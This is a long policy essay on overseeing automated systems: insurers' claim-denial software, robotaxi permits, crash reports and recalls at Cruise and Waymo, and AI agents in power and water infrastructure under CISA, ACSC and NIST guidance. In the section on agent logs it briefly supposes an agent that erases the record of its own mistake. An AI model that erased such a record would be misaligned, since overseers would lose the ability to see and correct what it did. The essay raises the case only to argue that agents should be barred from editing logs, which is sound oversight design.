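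A state could instead punish doctors who sign denials without reading them. That is fair to a doctor who had ten minutes to review the case, but not to one whose employer allowed two seconds. Fining the insurer penalizes the company that sets the pace. If an insurer saves $135 per denial and an audit checks one in 100, the fine for each wrong denial found must exceed $13,500 to make wrong denials unprofitable.

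Bauer argues that a regulator can observe whether a company assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether that reviewer could really overrule the software. In his view, only a commitment to pay when the review fails can demonstrate that the reviewer had this power. His paper is a theoretical model, and he runs a compliance firm. But the difficulty he describes is real, and it applies equally to the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires.

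### A denial without a reason

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary", which gave him nothing specific to dispute. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. This reason was specific but obviously bad, since he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

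Few people would spend seven months on a $350 bill. If the first letter had given a specific reason, he could have answered it immediately. With a specific reason, a clinic could also often correct a wrong code or send a missing physiotherapy record without an appeal. In the California lawsuit, Cigna says its letters do give specific reasons, name the coverage policy and explain how to appeal.

CMS told Virtix in March that providers in WISeR had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters. A clinic that gets a blank letter can't tell whether the software misread the notes, the policy excludes the treatment or a clinician judged the patient unsuitable, so it has to guess what to change before resubmitting. No one can hold the reviewing clinician responsible for a judgement they never wrote down.

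### The insurers' case

Insurers have good reasons to automate. Unnecessary treatment can hurt patients, and other customers pay for it through their premiums. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, notes that prior authorisation under WISeR could steer some people away from care they don't need. Alan Muney, who led the creation of PxDx, told ProPublica that it had saved billions of dollars and that reviewing each denial by hand would only add administrative expense.

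Software can also answer in seconds, while federal rules allow most public plans seven days for requests that aren't urgent. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, accept that patients could benefit from faster access to care, but they also cite reports of inappropriate denials. Software also applies a policy the same way to everyone, whereas two doctors may read the same file differently. This consistency helps only if the policy is sound. If a rule rejects every first test for vitamin D deficiency, software that follows it will wrongly deny each of those requests.

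Most of these benefits come from automating approvals. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a day and software immediately approves 8,800 of them. Doctors review the other 1,200, which takes 200 hours at ten minutes each. At $150 an hour, that costs $30,000, or $3 for each request received. The software will approve some treatments that a doctor would have refused, so the insurer should also audit a sample of approvals. For a costly or risky operation, it may want a doctor to review the request before it is approved or refused.

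## Robotaxi permits, crash reports and recalls

A robotaxi has to brake or turn within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve its actions first. A doctor reviewing insurance claims, by contrast, can stop a wrong denial before it is sent if she has time to read the file. Regulators of robotaxis must therefore rely on tests before the cars carry passengers and on records of what they do afterwards. These records are longer and better than those for any other AI agent that makes dangerous decisions in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

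In the United States, states decide whether a company may run cars without a driver. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and oversees recalls, but it doesn't approve cars before they go on the road.

### California's three stages

In California, a company must test its cars first with a safety driver who can take over, and then with nobody at the wheel, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy autonomous trucks, which California previously banned from its roads. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware,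 software and operations are safe.

Meeting the 50,000-mile requirement is weak evidence that a car is safe. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. By the rule of three, covering that distance without an injury crash rules out only rates above 60 per million miles, 16 times the human rate. Waymo's fleet now drives millions of miles a week and covers 50,000 in a few hours. The requirement may expose a car that fails constantly, but evidence that a car is safer than that has to come from the safety case, which the company writes itself.

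The new rules expand the DMV's powers over cars already in service. Police previously had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, but they can now send the company a notice. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, as well as crashes. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that people who drive the cars remotely need a permit, but remote assistants need only a valid driver's licence.

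A robotaxi company needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains that the DMV's new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. In August, after the DMV had approved a larger service area and a new vehicle for Waymo, the commission approved the matching passenger safety plan, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

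### Reporting crashes and recalling software

A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report any driverless-car crash that involves an alleged injury or an opened airbag, regardless of fault, as well as many minor crashes. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash, but have had five since June 2025. The 2025 changes also cut reporting for cars with driver assistance, which a person is still responsible for driving. A crash of such a car no longer has to be reported merely because the car needed towing, a change that Consumer Reports criticises (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*). In 2026 NHTSA applied to extend the whole scheme (*Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*).

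The federal reporting requirement applies only to crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine or drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything.

A recall starts when a company concludes that its vehicles have a safety defect, often under pressure from NHTSA. The company must describe the defect and the remedy in a public filing. The owner of an ordinary car may have to take it to a garage, but Waymo owns its cars and can update them all remotely, sometimes before it files. The filing still matters because NHTSA can later investigate whether the remedy worked. In May 2026, for example, Waymo recalled cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

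### The crash that ended Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misread the impact as a collision from the side and made the car pull over, which is normally a sensible way to avoid blocking traffic. The car dragged the woman, who was underneath it, about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, adding to her severe injuries.

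Cruise met the DMV the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. At the meeting, Cruise tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but didn't mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had seen only the first part and had learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy cars and to test them without a driver, because of the danger and the misrepresentation.

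The crash report was therefore on time but left out the most important fact. The permit gave California much more power, since it let the DMV take the cars off the road 22 days after the crash without winning a court case. The recall came two weeks later, when Cruise's driverless fleet was already idle. In the recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one crash every 10 million miles, 50,000 test miles would have had a 0.5% chance of revealing the fault.

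Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false one. Those fines were trivial next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company when it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. The risk of losing a permit gives a company a far stronger reason to report honestly, but only if it expects the regulator to find out when it doesn't.

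### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one but moved off too soon. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about the incident. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect allowed a car that was stopped or stopping for a bus to set off again while the lights were still flashing.

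The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, documented 19 such violations. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that five of them happened after Waymo reassured it about software updates in a letter of 5 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall.

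Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 cars, all of which already had the update. But the district's police chief said the company "respectfully declined to stop operating" at school hours, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

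The violations continued, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin had counted 24 by mid-January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order a recall, is examining incidents on 12 and 14 January along with the earlier ones. In at least one case, the vehicle asked a remote assistant in Michigan for help, but the assistant misidentified the bus and the violation still occurred, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

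On 9 November 2026, eleven months after the recall, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the remedy had worked. It said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported finishing the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March. A later fix may have succeeded, but violations could also have gone uncited because no camera or witness caught them.

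While Waymo worked on a defect that might kill a child, it could have kept its cars off the streets around Austin's schools for an hour or so, twice a day. That would have given up only a small part of the safety benefit of driving at school hours. Waymo's cars in Austin have had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. If they drove 45,000 miles a week there during school hours, human drivers covering the same miles would have had about one more injury crash every eight weeks. A full stop during those hours would have given up that whole benefit.

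### Back to a driver on the freeway

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. In the following months, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into work zones around Phoenix and San Francisco. After 13 such incidents, Waymo suspended freeway service and issued its sixth recall, covering about 4,000 cars, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. NHTSA said in its notice that the remedy was still under development and Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

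Freeway service later resumed. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic on a different freeway. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The company says the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

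The ban shows the value of a narrow restriction, because Waymo kept serving passengers on ordinary streets, whereas Cruise lost its whole driverless service. Waymo can also keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), which in effect returns its freeway driving to the first stage of testing. The order had effects outside California. Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways in every market, according to the motoring journalist Brian Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

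| | Cruise, 2023 | School buses, 2025–26 | Freeway closures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Another agency told the DMV about the dragging | The media and school bus cameras | Not the federal crash reports; the November cases involved no collision |
| State permit | Suspended after 22 days | Texas required none in 2025 | Restricted six days after the November closure incident |
| Crash report | Prompt but incomplete | None required unless a car hit something | None required unless a car hit something |
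| Recall | After five weeks, with the cars already idle | After 11 weeks; violations continued | In June; similar incidents in November led to another |

A software recall can reach every car overnight, far faster than replacing a part. But an update fixes a problem only if the company has diagnosed it correctly, and in two of these cases the problem persisted or came back. Regulators could ask for proof before they accept a software remedy, such as a closed-track test with real school buses. The test would have to reproduce the conditions in which the cars had failed, since violations continued after Austin's school district and Waymo held a test with buses in December 2025.

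### Waymo's safety record

These incidents don't establish whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers overall. Waymo regularly publishes a comparison between the crashes it must report to NHTSA and an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The estimate uses police records from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

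| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Any airbag opened | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| **Injury crashes by type** | | | |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
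| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes account for almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The comparison includes every crash regardless of fault, and better software can prevent only some of the crashes in which another driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a light.

These reductions are too large to be due to chance. With three serious crashes, the true expected number could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. The reductions have also changed little since an earlier Waymo study, which covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections.

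The main weakness is that Waymo did the analysis. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, mostly in papers by its own researchers, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. Some choices favour the company. Because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, even if the car may have contributed, to match police data, which don't count such vehicles either. A few serious crashes may be missing because Waymo couldn't obtain the police report in time.

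The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's injury crash rate is slightly lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but it is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and only 65% below it in Los Angeles, because human drivers in San Francisco crash nearly three times as often per mile. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars instead and still found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

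The comparison doesn't cover driving on freeways or in snow. Without freeway data, it can't show whether California's ban prevents more injuries than it causes by moving some of Waymo's freeway passengers into cars with human drivers. It also counts illegal passes of school buses only when someone gets hurt.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that Waymo's cars have driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year (*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*). But the right test is how many crashes Waymo's miles would normally produce, and 1,024 injury crashes are plenty for a comparison. The objection is much stronger for deaths, which are so rare that Waymo itself says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful result.

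### RAND's two estimates

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American rate was then 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had no deaths, they would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, by the statistical rule of three). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

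Waymo has now driven almost that distance, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone. RAND's death rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count that one. One death raises the necessary distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. The record therefore supports RAND's warning that test driving alone can't prove a low death rate before deployment. Regulators will have to infer the death rate partly from serious injuries, which are more common.

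In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared introducing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save lives overall in any of their long-run scenarios, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early deployment benefits people sooner, and the cars improve with use. Waymo cites this model as a reason not to wait for perfection.

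Waymo's record supports only part of the argument. Its cars have been safer than human drivers, and real use has exposed faults that testing missed, such as the one with school buses. But by Waymo's own figures, the cars' injury rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, far more than the 10% in the argument and closer to what RAND's cautious planner waits for. Nobody has run a large fleet known to be only slightly safer than people, so the claim that doing so would save lives remains untested.

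The model also depends on the public accepting such a fleet. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If cars that were 10% safer took over a tenth of all driving, they would prevent roughly 400 deaths a year but still be involved in about 3,600. Cruise lost its driverless permits over one injury and how the company disclosed it. A regulator that followed RAND's advice would need to explain beforehand why it would tolerate those 3,600 deaths, and would probably still face demands for a ban after the first few.

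More driving could offset some of the benefit, since robotaxis travel empty between passengers and may draw people away from buses. This seems a smaller worry, because at Waymo's injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### Blocked fire engines and cities without a say

Cities have complained about problems that crash statistics leave out. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in its way. California's Public Utilities Commission nevertheless voted 3–1 that month to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at all hours. The city could only object, because California leaves the decision to state agencies. Texas law also bars cities from regulating driverless cars, so Austin's school district could only make requests of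 robotaxi operators.

California's 2026 rules address the fire department's complaint. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them a way to move a car by hand. Local emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This should work for a burning building, but less well when the cars can't move. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections across the city. A whole fleet that stops at dead traffic lights can block streets that fire engines need, which is a more serious problem than one confused human driver.

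Most states have no such rules. In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a congressman from near San Francisco, introduced a bill to set national standards for how robotaxis deal with emergency crews. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) links the bill to incidents in which Waymo cars delayed responders and made large traffic jams worse. San Francisco's leaders support the bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

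Washington, DC, can write its own rules, and its plans suggest what other cities might do with more power. A revised bill of 9 November would cap each operator at 200 vehicles and let officials set how many cars one remote operator may handle. It would also give ride-hailing drivers the right to organise, according to *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). A fleet cap limits the damage from a fault that all the cars share, and the city could expand the service gradually by raising the cap as evidence came in. A permanent cap, however, would keep riders in human-driven cars, which crash more often. In favour of state control, the companies argue that a city may use safety rules to protect local jobs, and that a robotaxi can't easily follow different rules in every suburb. Neither point justifies denying a city control over a few streets at certain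 hours, which is all that Austin's schools wanted.

Britain gives local authorities a bigger role. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a robotaxi service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. The government must also consult the emergency services. It plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, but decided to allow pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. Wayve, a British developer, planned a pilot in London with Uber, and Waymo also chose London for a service.

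The Act makes the company behind the software responsible for how the car drives. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime under the Act, and senior managers can be personally liable, so concealment like Cruise's could lead to prosecution as well as a lost permit. The Act's safety standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, which is a higher standard than the average in Waymo's comparison, because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive, so British regulators will need other evidence, such as simulations of how a careful driver would have handled the same situations.

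## AI agents in power, water and other infrastructure

Unlike a robotaxi, which can usually pull over when its software can't handle a situation, a power grid can't stop while engineers look for a fault, because supply has to match demand every second. Software for power and water also acts on physical equipment through operational technology, the controllers, sensors and switches that run pumps, valves and generators. An operator can correct a wrong chlorine setting at a waterworks in seconds, but some of the badly treated water may already be on its way to people's taps.

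Faults also spread from one system to another. During a freeze in February 2021, Texas ran so short of electricity that grid operators ordered cuts affecting millions of homes. Some of the cuts made the shortage worse by hitting gas facilities that supplied power stations. Many of those facilities lost power because they weren't on the utilities' lists of critical customers. An AI agent working from the same lists could have made the same mistake.

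In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI copes well with variation like that in its training data but may behave unpredictably in a crisis unlike anything in that data. They conclude that operators should match the degree of human oversight to the task. They describe four modes of oversight, which the table applies to a power grid.

| Oversight mode | Who decides | Example on a grid | Time available |
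|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation within limits | Software, inside fixed safety limits | Releasing battery power when a power station fails | Less than a second |
| Human on the loop | Software, though an operator can take over | Scheduling repairs to a transformer that runs hot | Days |
| Human in the loop | An operator, who must approve each action | Cutting off a district before an expected shortage | Minutes |
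| Human in command | Managers and officials, who set goals and limits | Choosing which customers must keep their power | Months |

### Milliseconds and minutes

Suppose a small American grid carries 2,000 megawatts and suddenly loses a power station that supplies 200. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, starts to fall at a rate of

60 × (200 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (2 × H)

hertz per second, where H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines could supply its full load. If H is 4, the frequency falls by 0.75 hertz in the first second. At 59.3 hertz, the level used in Texas, relays start disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. That leaves about 0.9 seconds, too little for a person to read an alarm. A battery that supplies the missing 200 megawatts after 0.2 seconds stops the fall at about 59.85 hertz, and nobody loses power.

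Suppose that at 4.40 pm the software forecasts a shortage of 100 megawatts at 5 pm and proposes cutting power to a district of 60,000 people. The operator has time to ask whether a factory could shut down instead, and she may know that the district's hospital is repairing its backup generator. Sharma and Pursiainen don't discuss this example, but they want human approval before any action whose failure could cause major physical or social harm. That approval is much less useful if the software presents a single option at 4.59, when the operator has no time to look for alternatives.

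The two decisions are not always distinct. When the relays act at 59.3 hertz, they also cut off whole districts without an operator's approval. Engineers decided months earlier which districts the relays would disconnect and in what order. If a decision is grave and must be made faster than a person can act, people can control it only by making the choices beforehand. They also need to review those choices regularly, because a district may have gained a hospital or a gas compressor since the engineers drew up the list.

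An operator who is on the loop also depends on software for information. In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility stalled without warning. For more than an hour, its operators didn't realise how badly their part of the grid was failing, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that people judge badly under stress and that a flood of alerts can overwhelm them. They sort tasks by reasoning, with no experiment comparing the modes, so their paper is a sensible starting point but doesn't prove that a particular mode is safe.

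### AI near the machinery

Governments have mostly responded with advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others, nine agencies in seven countries, advises operators to understand the risks of AI, check whether a job needs it, put someone in charge of governing and testing it, and build in oversight and a way to fail safely.

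The agencies say that the AI used close to the equipment is usually a predictive model, which learns from sensor readings to detect early signs of a fault. Language models more often work in the business network, on data that the operator has copied out of the control system. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" about operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false answers. A language model would also be too slow to stabilise a grid.

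In one worked example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and asks whether established technology would do the job. It also considers the consequences of a wrong prediction, which in this case would mainly be replacing a part that still works.

The agencies prefer designs in which the control system sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. If the maintenance software is wrong about a generator, it then can't shut the generator down. Where AI controls equipment directly, the agencies want operators to limit what it can do without human approval, because a problem may escalate before anyone notices. They suggest using safety thresholds and independent sensors to trigger human intervention, and falling back to ordinary automation or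 manual control when the AI performs badly.

This advice leaves room for the battery that reacts in 0.2 seconds, because the agencies say "limit", not "forbid". The alternative to AI in that job is usually an older automatic controller, not a person. AI therefore has to outperform a device that engineers have tested for years and can explain, and the older device can stay as the fallback.

Staff can fall back on manual control only if they still know how to use it. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI lose the skills they need when it fails, and recommend training staff to check its output against other instruments or their own senses. A waterworks that needs manual control once every five years would have to pay for regular drills, even though they would seem unnecessary in most years.

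Operators may also get AI without choosing it, since manufacturers now build it into some control devices. The agencies advise operators to demand contracts that require sellers to disclose these features, let operators switch them off, and warn customers if they find the AI can give improper advice. They also suggest asking whether the device can work without a constant internet connection. A large utility can probably insist on such terms, but a small town's waterworks may have to accept what the manufacturer offers.

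### Agents for low-risk work only

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the most specific advice on agents. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published it on 1 May with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It covers agents built on language models, in infrastructure and elsewhere.

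A water company might use an agent to manage maintenance for 500 pumps. The agent would read vibration data, decide which pumps need attention, order parts and book repair crews. Under the principle of least privilege, the company would give it only the access these tasks require. It could read sensor data and write to the repair calendar, but it couldn't change a pump's speed. Singapore's framework limits an agent's tools in much the same way, and both it and the agencies' guidance recommend giving each agent its own identity. The agencies add that permissions should expire when a task ends, and that the company should check them at every request, since a permission that made sense at launch may be out of date months later.

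The company should also separate the agent from other systems, so that a failure in the repair calendar can't affect the pumps. The company might use one agent to read the data and another to place orders, with strict checks on what passes between them.

Logs should record which tools the agent used, what information it retrieved and what it did. The agencies advise preventing agents from writing to the logs and having a person approve any request to delete them. Otherwise, an agent asked to free up disk space might erase the record of its own mistake. But the agencies admit that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find what matters.

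The company needs to be able to undo what the agent does. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of the system to return to, and requiring a person's approval for actions where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The company, not the agent, decides which actions need approval. The agent should also stop and ask when it is unsure, but the company can't rely on that alone.

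Restoring software to its earlier settings doesn't always repair damage to the equipment it controls. For example, abruptly stopping a large pump can change the pressure enough to burst a water main. For actions like this, approval beforehand matters far more than the ability to undo them.

The agencies advise organisations to limit their use of agents, but don't call for a pause. They say organisations should, for now, use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, start with clearly defined ones, and expand an agent's access and autonomy in stages. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they advise organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

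This caution is reasonable, because the agencies think the limits of current tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. But they don't say how to tell when practices have matured, which is the same weakness as a staged release without a pass mark. It also isn't obvious which tasks are low-risk. Delaying a repair by a week does little harm at a pumping station with a working spare pump, but it could leave a town without water if the spare is already broken. The water company would have to classify each repair by the current state of its equipment, and an agent may not have that information.

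The agencies also acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities", so some operators have evidently already gone beyond low-risk tasks. The recommendations in CISA's short announcement (2026) include limited access, layered defences and monitoring, but the announcement omits the most restrictive part of the guidance, the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

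### What operators must do

CISA's document on operational technology includes a disclaimer that its advice is voluntary and imposes no requirements, so operators do not break the law merely by ignoring it.

American electricity companies must also follow reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. One standard requires a company to check at least every 35 days for new security patches for its more important control systems. Within another 35 days, it must either install each applicable patch or adopt a dated plan to reduce the risk in some other way. A related standard requires companies to test changes to their most critical systems before making them, where technically feasible. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

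These rules apply whether a person or an AI agent makes the change. If a maintenance agent installed an untested update in a major control centre, the company could be in breach. But the two standards don't set how much autonomy an agent may have, so the advice to use agents only for low-risk work is not binding. The standards also mainly cover large power stations and high-voltage lines, and leave most local distribution to the states.

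American water companies have fewer binding duties than power companies. Those serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks every five years, including risks to their electronic systems. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of waterworks. It withdrew the instruction that October, after three states and two water industry associations sued. The same agent could therefore face detailed federal rules on software changes at a power company and hardly any at a waterworks.

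The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As Sharma and Pursiainen note, the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation of such systems, and its postponed rules on human oversight won't apply to them until December 2027 at the earliest.

### NIST's standards for agents

Voluntary standards can become binding if a regulator adopts them or a customer writes them into a contract. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of the preparatory work. It develops technical standards and guidelines but doesn't regulate companies.

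NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, launched in February 2026, has three parts. NIST brings companies together and produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. It works with developers on open protocols, which are shared rules for connecting agents to software and to one another. It also researches how to test agents' security and how an agent can prove its identity and its authority to act. The initiative is meant to speed up deployment as well as make it safer, because NIST wants companies to adopt agents widely and with confidence, and wants to secure American dominance in the technology.

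The work is still at an early stage. NIST collected comments on agents' security and identity in the spring. In late October it published the second post in its blog series on identity, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft that defines and classifies attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. A common vocabulary is useful because companies can't compare incidents they describe differently, but it doesn't establish whether a water company's maintenance agent is safe enough.

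NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including shutting down unwanted activity, strengthening containment before an agent resumes work, and notifying the government. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

None of this work is specific to control systems. CISA and its partners noted in 2025 that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. A standard written for an office agent might accept a two-second delay or a restart that would be dangerous at a power station. Electricity and water companies will probably need separate standards, or at least extra requirements, and these will take more time.

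### The patching dilemma

The software that operators already use is becoming harder to defend. AI now finds flaws quickly, and whoever finds one first can fix it or exploit it. An operator that takes months to install a patch is therefore more exposed than it was a few years ago, even if it uses no AI.

Hurried patches cause new failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes a series of outages in November. Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed on 11 November, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix the company began installing over the summer. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. On 17 November, the NSA lost an internal network it uses for classified communication.

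The government and the companies involved said no evidence tied these outages to one another or to a cyberattack. Microsoft also said its outage did not stem from AI or agents. The clearest link to AI is indirect. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to that patching, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected.

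Faster discovery of software flaws can change whether a company should test a patch before installing it. Suppose a water company learns of a flaw in the server that displays the state of its pumps. If it installs the patch at once, there is a 4% chance of an outage that costs $500,000, an expected loss of $20,000. A week of testing cuts the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $5,000, so testing saves $15,000. But a break-in during that week would cost $10 million, so testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in is below 0.15%. If AI raises that chance from 0.05% to 0.5%, the expected loss from a week's delay rises from $5,000 to $50,000, and the company should install the patch immediately.

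A third option is to disconnect the server from outside networks while the company tests the patch. If that removes nine tenths of the risk, the expected loss from waiting falls back to $5,000 and testing is worthwhile again, though staff may have to drive to the pumping stations that week instead of checking them from home. Separating systems therefore gives the company time to patch carefully, as well as containing a faulty agent. If the company has two such servers, it can patch the spare first and switch over only when the spare has run properly for a day.

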